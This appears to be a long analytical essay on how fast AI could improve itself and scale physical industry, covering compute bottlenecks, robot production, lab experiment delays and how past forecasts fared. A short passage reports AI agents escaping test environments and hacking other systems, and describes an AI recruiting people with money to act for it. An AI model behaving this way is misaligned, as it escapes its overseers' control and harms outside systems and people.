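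Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. They cite another source for an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a public model. Automating the researchers would not, by itself, provide more computing power for these experiments.

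None of this work needs a humanoid robot. Chip factories already run on specialised machines and human technicians. The important questions are how far AI can improve using existing chips and how long it takes to make more.

### Three loops, with different delays

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. The software loop would drive a software intelligence explosion. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them), so that existing factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by mining the raw materials and building and running the factories.

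| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it can sustain an acceleration alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 1 to 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then about a year to print as many chips as already exist | 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000 times, with energy captured on Earth |

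The gains are in effective computing power. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough, and the chances do not account for obstacles such as regulation and war.

Only the third loop needs robots. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of an acceleration at about 75 per cent with the first two loops and about 90 per cent with all three. On these estimates, robots that could do everything would add about 15 percentage points, which is modest given how prominent robots are in the popular picture.

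The 75 per cent may be too high, though. Davidson and colleagues treat chip technology as purely mental work, but they also point out that its experiments have to take place in the physical world. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice and isn't written down where an AI could learn it. People can run the experiments for the AI, but only as fast as people and factories can work.

How much weak robots matter depends on how far software advances first. In Davidson and colleagues' rapid scenario, software improvements are equivalent to at least a million times more computing power, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in the other loops. In the bumpy scenario, software stalls after a thousandfold gain, and further AI progress has to wait for hardware. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology can sustain an acceleration, so AI far beyond human ability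 arrives only after a long industrial expansion. Weak robots would greatly slow the gradual scenario but would barely affect the first stage of the rapid one.

### When experiments run short of chips

Even the software loop has a physical limit, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. A simple model from economics shows how much this could matter. Let K be the computing power available for research and L the research labour, whether human or AI, with both starting at 1. Effective research is then

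(0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily thinking and chips can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, so enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. When ρ is far below zero, they are more like lorries and drivers, and hiring more drivers doesn't move more goods without more lorries.

If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and effective research approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ). The ceiling is 2 if ρ = −1 and 32 if ρ = −0.2. If ρ is zero or above, there is no ceiling.

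| ρ | Research with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

The ceiling of 32 is hard to reach. A thousand times as much labour raises research only tenfold, and a million times as much only about 24-fold. A small change in ρ therefore determines whether the result is a software explosion or a useful but limited speed-up.

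Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute between researchers and computing. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If researchers become more expensive relative to computing, a company that can easily substitute computing for researchers will buy much more computing per researcher. The size of this response gives the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), and ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ.

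They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes ρ about 0.61 and removes the ceiling. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

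Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher. Measured in raw computing power, this looks like a switch from an expensive input to a cheap one. But the largest models grew even faster than computing power got cheaper, so the cost of each experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if their researchers couldn't do without such experiments.

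Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites industry experience that many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones. An AI that was better than people at predicting which ideas would work in large experiments could do more with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's model assumes no such improvement.

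They also had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which the second version is supposed to measure. The estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments suggests a very different ratio. A different ratio would not change the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

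No later estimate has settled the matter, and Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies ask their research managers how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Such a survey would be cheap, but its accuracy would depend on the managers' guesses. Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion 49 per cent of the time, but they left out the computing power needed for experiments. A shortage of it could prevent some of those explosions.

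*TasteVal* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It had Claude Opus 5.0 do research with different amounts of time to think, and the model got more out of its computing power when it thought for longer. At the highest setting, the model often predicted numerical results before running an experiment and decided in advance what would make it stop. Careful thought can therefore replace some experiments, which is evidence against a very negative ρ.

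*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave the coding agent Codex more powerful chips. The agent's papers did not improve, because its weakness was in designing experiments. Their average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. An agent like this could improve a great deal without more chips, but the result doesn't show what would limit a team that already designs its experiments well.

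### One large gain, or many?

Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, expects the shortage of chips to stop the loop early. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports his interview with the No Priors podcast. He rejects the simple Amdahl's law calculation that automating 99 per cent of researchers' work would make progress a hundred times as fast. He says that when he ran research at OpenAI in 2024, the limit was the supply of chips, where they were and how they were connected, rather than the number of engineers.

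McGrew estimates that companies make about 35 per cent of the discoveries their chips would allow. Fully automated researchers might raise this to 90 per cent, a gain he compares to the step from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90 to 99 per cent would make little difference, and progress would again depend on more chips. Even an AI that could design a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture nearly all of a star's energy, would need existing bulldozers to clear the site for a factory that makes more of them.

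Going from 35 to 90 per cent is a gain of about 2.6 times. METR measured a doubled pace at Anthropic, which is within that range and so doesn't count against McGrew. A fivefold speedup on roughly the same research chips would be strong evidence that he is wrong. The 35 per cent is also only his judgement, and a much better researcher might get more from a chip than McGrew thinks possible. McGrew now runs Arda, a company that automates factories, so he has a commercial interest in the view that the physical world is the bottleneck.

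One reply is that better algorithms need fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. They also report that training a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019. If AI speeds up this kind of progress, the same chips can run more and more experiments, and McGrew's single gain could be followed by many others.

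But, as Whitfill and Wu mention in a footnote, a company can also use a better algorithm to make its best model more capable. An experiment at the scale of that model then takes as much computing as before, so the company can run no more of them on the same chips. The reply to McGrew is therefore much stronger if companies can learn what they need from smaller models. It also depends on efficiency continuing to improve quickly. In 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, the return on efficiency was lower than the return on capability, which makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck.

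Automated researchers also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total computing stays fixed, running more automated researchers leaves less of it for experiments.

The total does not stay fixed for long, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months.

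The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of chips. If research computing kept pace with growth of 3.3 times a year, it would grow about 11-fold in two years, raising a ceiling of 2 to about 22. A chip shortage would therefore slow an explosion to the growth rate of the chip supply, which is still extremely fast compared with most industries. People have achieved this growth with conventional machinery rather than humanoids. However, Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit the supply of chips.

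### Experiments that can't be hurried

An AI could become far better than any person at AI research and still have to wait for cells to grow. In *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, Quinn (2026) argues that debates about takeoff neglect this bandwidth, which is how quickly an AI can act on the world and find out what happened. A command to build a program can process a great deal of code and return detailed error messages in milliseconds, while hiring somebody to order a protein from a laboratory takes far longer.

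Two people could agree about how fast AI will improve itself and still disagree about what happens next. In some early predictions, only seconds passed between the first general AI and "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves. That would require the AI to become clever enough to get nanotechnology right at the first attempt. If it needed a lot of trial and error, it would have to wait for each trial, however clever it was.

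*Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes AI agents that develop the controls and robot skills a laboratory needs, while people set the goals and approve the plans. One experiment at the University of Toronto made quantum dots, tiny crystals that can glow, in 19 robotic stages that included eight hours at 60 °C. A faster AI could plan the next experiment in less time, but if each one depended on the result of the last, the laboratory could complete at most three a day.

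One way around the delay is to run many reactions at once, as the same experiment did with 96. This works well when researchers can list the possibilities in advance, but much less well when each result determines what to try next. A better theory could also make some experiments unnecessary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that automation could raise the output of research in every field, but limits this argument to the thinking part of research. Whether more computing power also speeds up the experiments depends on the field.

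Many experiments also require manual skill. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) reports that scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and only a few hundred have been automated. At Harvard, Grace Chahyadinata implants tiny lenses in mouse brains. New students can take half an hour just to get the animal's head into the frame, and she finds it hard to explain how she judges the right spot. Michelle Lee, whose company Medra AI builds laboratory robots, expects robots to take five to ten years to reach full human dexterity, while Ken Goldberg thinks they are "not even close".

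Laboratories don't have to wait for such robots, since they already employ people who can do the manual work. But those people can't work a thousand times faster just because an AI has a thousand times as many ideas. In biology, a software explosion might at first mostly produce a long backlog of good experiments that no one has had time to run.

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI will quickly surpass human experts by a wide margin once it automates AI research. It is much less sure that these AIs would then invent molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Almost nobody has estimated how hard such technologies are to develop. Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, assuming a specific number and speed of AIs, and working out how long they would need to develop it.

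Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, as evidence that such forecasts can succeed. The first rocket did not reach space until 41 years later, so the example also shows how long it can take to build something after somebody has shown that it is possible. We lack estimates of how much of a delay like this a large workforce of AI engineers could save.

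### What an AI can do without a body

An AI doesn't need a robot to affect the world outside its data centre. It can write software that people rely on and break into software that others wrote, even if robots still struggle with laundry. A July 2026 article in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* discusses whether people should have foreseen OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

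Software also controls a lot of machinery. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a common way for AI agents to operate microscopes, robotic arms and machines that measure out liquids. Connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months, and Anthropic says the standard reduces this to hours or minutes. Agents can then run experiments around the clock, change the settings as results come in, and sometimes recover from a hardware fault without help. The standard works only with devices that a program can control, so a person still has to operate the frame used for mouse surgery by hand.

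For everything else, an AI can ask people. A scientist may carry out an experiment because an AI suggested it, and a contractor may order a protein without knowing or caring who designed it. This influence has limits, because people can refuse, make mistakes or ask awkward questions, and most expect to be paid. But an AI with good ideas and access to money would need to persuade only enough people to do the job.

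An opinion column in News India Times, *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, uses the Manhattan Project to argue that intelligence is not enough. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 per cent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Four-fifths of the money went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. This is a good argument that even a brilliant design still has to be built, but a poor argument that an AI would need robots, because human construction workers built the plants.

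## How fast could machines build more machines?

The Manhattan Project could hire only so many people to build its plants. If robots could do all physical work, including making robots, factories could produce workers too. The runaway growth in production that might follow is called an industrial explosion. It is the part of the popular picture that requires capable robots, though most need not look like people.

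In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, who become much more productive.
2. Robots and other machines take over all physical work and can collectively make more of themselves. No single robot has to copy itself. Some factories make parts for the machines that make parts for other machines.
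3. Nanotechnology takes over, since smaller things tend to copy themselves faster, as bacteria do compared with animals.

They expect this to begin after an intelligence explosion, because AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work and there is far more data on how people do it. They also expect it to go more slowly than the intelligence explosion. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

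The first stage needs no new robots. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output and make organisations three times as productive. People who lost office jobs to AI could also take manual jobs, doubling the number of manual workers. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests in its summary that this increase could happen within a few years.

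All three factors look generous. The best workers in a firm produce about 1.5 to 2 times the average, so doubling output would require making nearly everyone as productive as the best. Top firms may owe some of their lead to better machines, which advice alone can't supply. In many countries most people already do manual work, so there are too few office workers to double the manual workforce. More cautious factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.2 would still multiply output by 3.6, which is a huge gain. But it would happen only once, because people can only work so efficiently.

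### A robot that pays for itself

To estimate the speed of the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar imagine robots that can do every physical task as well as a person, under the control of AI as skilled as the best workers. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three shifts instead of one and is twice as productive as the average worker, so it does six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000, the time it takes to repay its cost is

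100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months

In Binder's example of a cheaper robot, a $30,000 machine that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

Real robots are far from this, since they often take three to ten times as long as a person to do the same task. At a fifth of an average worker's speed, a $100,000 robot working day and night would do $24,000 worth of work a year, so it would have to last more than four years to repay its cost.

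Even for the imaginary robot, five months is too short a doubling time. Manufacturers spread the cost of a factory over many years of production, perhaps ten, so the price of each robot includes only a small part of it. But if the number of robots is to double every year, somebody has to build as much factory space again within the year. The factory cost of each robot is then ten times as high. Let f be the share of the $100,000 price that pays for factories, and T the doubling time in years. The robots can just pay for their own doubling when

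240,000 × T = 100,000 × ((1 − f) + f × 10/T)

The left side is what one robot earns in that time. The right side is the cost of another robot plus its share of the cost of a new factory.

| Share of the price that pays for factories | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
| 50% | 19 months |
| All | 24 months |

Davidson and Hadshar do this calculation more roughly and get one to two years. Construction time is a problem as well as cost, because a factory usually takes a year or two to build, and doubling every five months would mean building new ones within weeks. They then reduce their estimate to about a year or less, reasoning that perhaps half the cost of making a robot today pays for human thinking, which AI could do cheaply.

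Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a second calculation. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they made only more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The first doubling would probably take longer, because a bakery can't start making machine tools. The paper's main text puts the result at about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

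The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Robots that doubled every year would multiply 64-fold in that time.

The doublings could also get faster. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles between one and five times. Suppose robots become half as expensive to make after every three doublings, and this halves the doubling time. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But animals eat material that other living things have already made, while a factory has to start with ore. Davidson and Hadshar also recognise that if any one kind of equipment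 stayed expensive, it could hold back all the rest.

### An economy without human workers

Binder also arrives at a doubling time of about a year, using the accounts of a whole economy. Every five years the US government asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and uses the answers to compile input-output tables. The entry for aluminium might show how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to make. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

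Binder used the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and tables of the buildings and equipment each industry holds. He treated robots and chips as equipment that the economy makes for itself and uses in place of human workers. He then applied a method John von Neumann devised for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

A simple example is an economy with only two industries, steelworks that make steel and workshops that turn it into machines. Each machine in a steelworks makes 6 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a workshop builds 3 new machines a year, using 4 tonnes of steel for each. Machines never wear out and need no operators. The owners have 90 machines and must decide how many to put in each industry.

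| Machines in steelworks | Machines in workshops | Tonnes of steel | New machines in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 180 | 45 |
| 45 | 45 | 270 | 67 |
| 60 | 30 | 360 | 90 |
| 75 | 15 | 450 | 45 |

With 60 machines in the steelworks and 30 in the workshops, the steelworks produce exactly enough steel to keep the workshops busy. The owners' 90 machines grow to 180 after one year and, if they keep the same proportions, 360 after two. The maximum growth rate is therefore 100 per cent a year. Von Neumann's method finds the equivalent balance for 402 industries.

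Now suppose every machine needs an operator and the country has only 90 operators. A 91st machine would stand idle, so nobody would build it. Binder thinks this is the main reason real economies grow so slowly. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff many extra factories.

The small economy also helps explain some of Binder's other results. If the owners used half their output for houses and holidays, they would add only 45 machines in the first year, and doubling would take about 20 months. Binder gives the same figure for a real automated economy that reinvests half its output. If each new machine took an extra year to install, growth would settle at about 62 per cent a year, doubling the number of machines every 17 months. Binder finds that construction delays lengthen the full economy's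 doubling time from about a year, but it stays well under two years.

Problems in a single industry slow growth less than one might expect. If steelmaking became half as productive, the owners would move more machines into it and growth would fall to 60 per cent, not 50. Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change his result, because they are a small part of total output. But this applies only when inputs become more expensive, not when they become unavailable, since the workshops would soon have to close if the steelworks did.

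Binder assumes no new technology. He expects the true maximum growth rate to be higher, because American production methods of 2017 suit human workers much better than robots. Scarcer raw materials would slow growth, though mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Giving up fossil fuels would slow it more, bringing the doubling time closer to two years.

His agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than it looks. They credit him and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their second calculation, and both estimates rely on American figures for what existing equipment can produce.

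### Starting from today's factories

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already consists mainly of automated factories and the industries that supply them. Today's economy makes many consumer goods but few robots and not enough machine tools. Binder calculates that if the necessary AI arrived now, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

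*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how quickly people could build robots without much help from the robots themselves. In 2025, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and about 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing. Robotic arms are a mature product, and their output takes about eight years to double.

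Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots suddenly becomes enormous at the end of 2027 because robots can do most manual work. They compare this with wartime industries. American production of fighter planes, for example, was growing by a quarter each year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. Based on this comparison and on what a robot factory needs, they find it plausible that manufacturers could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

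Building the factories would take much of the first year. A new factory takes six to nine months in China if everything goes well, and at least two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world's present output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it.

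Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. This workforce is small, so replacing it with robots would do little to shorten the main delays. Robots would help more by building factories faster and making the scarce parts, but Denain and Rivière expect this to matter only after the first few waves of production.

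These figures can be used to test a popular forecast. Azernews' *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* reports that Musk expects about a billion humanoids by 2036. If production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and doubled every year after that, the total would pass a billion during 2036. The forecast is therefore physically conceivable, but it requires robots that can do most manual work by the end of 2027, a very successful start, and then six consecutive annual doublings.

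80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) calculates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled annually, which is slightly slower than Tesla's car production grew in many years. The timeline depends heavily on how much superintelligent AI would speed this up. 80,000 Hours guesses that it could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones, which would cut the 17 years to between about 1.7 and 8.5.

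### Tasks that resist automation

Binder's growth rate also depends on robots being able to do all the work. Folding towels is a small part of what an industrial economy needs. Using machines to make other machines also requires harder skills like those Newman lists, which include tightening a bolt in a cramped space, repairing an engine and making a new plan when a bolt gets stuck.

Binder replies that a few tasks that robots can't do would matter less than people think, because workers could move to them from the automated tasks. Suppose a product takes 20 equally long tasks and 100 people make it, with five on each task. If robots take over 19 of the tasks, all 100 people can do the last one, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for automating 95 per cent of a job. Binder expects people will probably have worked out how to automate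 the remaining tasks by then.

A 20-fold increase is a little over four doublings, so at Binder's pace engineers would have four to nine years to do it. His reply also assumes that the released workers can do the remaining task and live near it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that many such tasks are scattered around the world. If robots can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Other people have to climb telephone poles or pull fibre-optic cable through crawl spaces.

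Lee is debating Ajeya Cotra of METR about self-sufficient AI, which could maintain itself and keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. Self-sufficiency is a much stricter condition than an industrial explosion needs, since people will still be available to help. When Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could do the jobs that millions of robots couldn't, Lee doubts it and thinks it could take millions of people or many more. Even tens of millions would be a small share of the world's workers, so his answer is less of a problem for Binder than for Cotra.

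Their disagreement over chip factories matters more, because every robot needs chips. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production, because so much depends on unwritten knowledge, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her point about training is convincing as long as the experts are still at work and willing to teach their replacements. Trial and error would require physical experiments, which are slow because a mistake in a chip factory can take a long time to show up.

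The same problem applies to everything else in a factory's supply chain. The essay *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* argues that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself is the entire economy. To get around this, it proposes a machine that makes some of its own parts and relies on suppliers for those it can't make. Such machines could be very useful, but their numbers could grow only as fast as the supply of bought parts.

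Repairs, which the payback example doesn't include, could also use up much of the gain. Lee describes a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week and which has to go back to the factory. A robot population can grow only if its members do more than enough work to repair and replace themselves.

Governments may not allow such rapid growth either. Binder agrees that regulation will slow it but thinks stopping it would be very hard, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one state banned the robots, its neighbours would still get rich, and a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as a rival growing at the same rate. This is a good reason to doubt that a permanent worldwide ban would last. It is a weaker reason to doubt that governments could delay growth, because each new mine, power line and chip plant needs permission, and a country can't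 easily replace local infrastructure such as power lines with imports.

### Robots making robots in 2026

Robotic arms have long helped to make other robots, but the recent news is about humanoids. Actualno's *Бъдещето е тук* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTECH has opened a factory in Liuzhou to make one humanoid every ten minutes and up to 10,000 a year. The robots there unpack, sort and arrange the components and carry them to the assembly stations. This is useful, but it's mostly the kind of moving and sorting that robots already do in warehouses.

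A Bulgarian headline in September called UBTECH's factory the first in the world where robots assemble robots. A month later, Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) made the same claim about XPENG, another Chinese company, which had started automated production of its IRON humanoid. Neither headline reliably indicates how much of the work the robots do.

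TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux* describes a three-minute video from 1X of the factory in Hayward, California, where it makes its home robot, NEO. NEO robots carry, sort and gather parts there, while lathes and other computer-controlled machines shape the components. A large team of people puts the robots together, and the video shows one of the site's 200 employees carefully fitting a robot's face.

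Apptronik, a Texas company, has not gone as far. According to The Rundown Robotics, it has agreed to a pilot with the manufacturer Jabil in which its Apollo humanoid robots could eventually work on the line that makes them.

The last few human jobs in a factory can persist for years. A reader of *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* described a former employer that had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate production. Its robotic cells could cut, clean and measure metal parts, and often ran for more than six hours without help. But the factory still needed people on site, and some cells needed frequent attention.

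Some company leaders expect a breakthrough soon. Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* reports that David Reger, who runs the German company Neura Robotics, predicted in August that robots would take over every physical task in two to five years. That same month, Unitree's head, Wang Xingxing, thought robotics might need a decade to reach its "ChatGPT moment", but he shortened his estimate to one or two years after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. His standard for success, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, is a robot that completes 80 per cent of its tasks in 80 per cent of unfamiliar places. That would be remarkable for a household robot, but a factory with the same failure rate of one task in five would produce very few working robots.

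RJ Scaringe, who runs the electric car company Rivian, also thinks robotics is progressing far faster than most people realise. In Big Technology's *Rivian CEO*, he says Rivian's plant has 6,000 robots and 7,000 people, and that more advanced robots could do all the people's jobs. But he expects the change to take several decades, even though he founded a company that makes factory robots and would profit if it came sooner.

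## How earlier forecasts have fared

Reger's forecast of two to five years and Scaringe's of several decades can't both be right. It is too early to check either, but many older forecasts can now be checked. Forecasts about software should be scored separately from forecasts about machines in the physical world, because several people have done well on one kind and badly on the other.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

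Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. About 22 of those 26 years have passed without it, but his range will have been right if the AI Futures Project's revised dates are correct. In the same essay, he expected people to have the means to create it within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. He relied mostly on the steady growth of computing power, which has turned out to matter a great deal. But one guess with a 26-year range is weak evidence about any forecasting method, and Vinge gave no dates for robots.

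Kurzweil is easier to score because he made so many predictions. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 himself and counted 86 per cent as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade them, and they found about as many wrong as right. Armstrong also divided the 2019 list into 105 statements, and his 34 volunteers judged more than half of them clearly false.

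Kurzweil's physical predictions for 2019 did badly. He expected reliable household robots that did the cleaning and other chores to be everywhere, and nearly all roads to have automated driving systems. By 2019 many homes had a robot vacuum cleaner, but nobody could buy a robot that did household chores in general, and almost no roads had automated driving systems. His prediction that people would be starting relationships with automated personalities was only a few years early, since chatbots made this common soon after 2022. His best-known prediction, human-level AI by 2029, seemed absurdly early to most researchers in 1999 and now looks quite reasonable.

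### Brooks marks his own work

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. The most recent scores are in Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He thinks his predictions have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 | Language models, in 2023 |
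| A talking assistant with long-term memory, in use | 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| A laboratory robot that gets around almost any home, including steps | 2026 | None by January 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026 |
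| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Very slow progress |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a city | 2032 | Waymo, about eight years early, with remote human help |

Most of these predictions, such as "no earlier than 2030", are wrong only if the event happens before the date given. Someone who chose late dates for everything would therefore have an excellent record whenever progress was slow. Brooks partly corrects for this by marking himself as too optimistic when an event still looks far away.

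He has also sometimes been too pessimistic about hardware. His worst miss is the driverless taxi. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he described but depend on hidden human help, and he is reluctant to give Waymo full credit. The help affects the company's costs, but passengers in San Francisco can already use nearly the same service he expected no earlier than 2032. He also says he did not foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from a total of 46 to 582 in eight years.

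Some of Brooks's newer judgements quickly became outdated. In January he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real taxi service, and that he would not be surprised if the Cybercab, its car without a steering wheel, never came into use. By November Tesla was carrying passengers without a driver in eight cities, and was using the Cybercab in two of them. Brooks also wrote that many humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work, but Figure's robot had by then moved more than 90,000 parts at BMW.

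He has done worse on language models. He gets credit for expecting something big "beyond" deep learning around 2023, based on a paper that already existed, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models, which are strictly a form of deep learning. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported his warning in January 2024 that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might come soon. Investment and progress have both grown enormously since then.

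In his latest scorecard, Brooks still describes a language model as producing something that sounds like an answer, and he expects the important advances to come from mechanisms that keep models "boxed in". Ten months later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Brooks could fairly reply that Lean is such a mechanism, but Lean only checks proofs, and his description of language models gives little reason to expect that one could find this proof.

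### The promises about self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the favourite example of people who expect robots to take a long time. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, told a TED audience that his eldest son, then 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. In August 2016 Ford promised large numbers of cars with no steering wheel or pedals for taxi services by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025.

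None of these forecasts came true on time. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise got further and carried passengers in San Francisco, but one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and GM later shut the service down. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. The target dates for 18 have passed, and by his count none of those predictions has come true.

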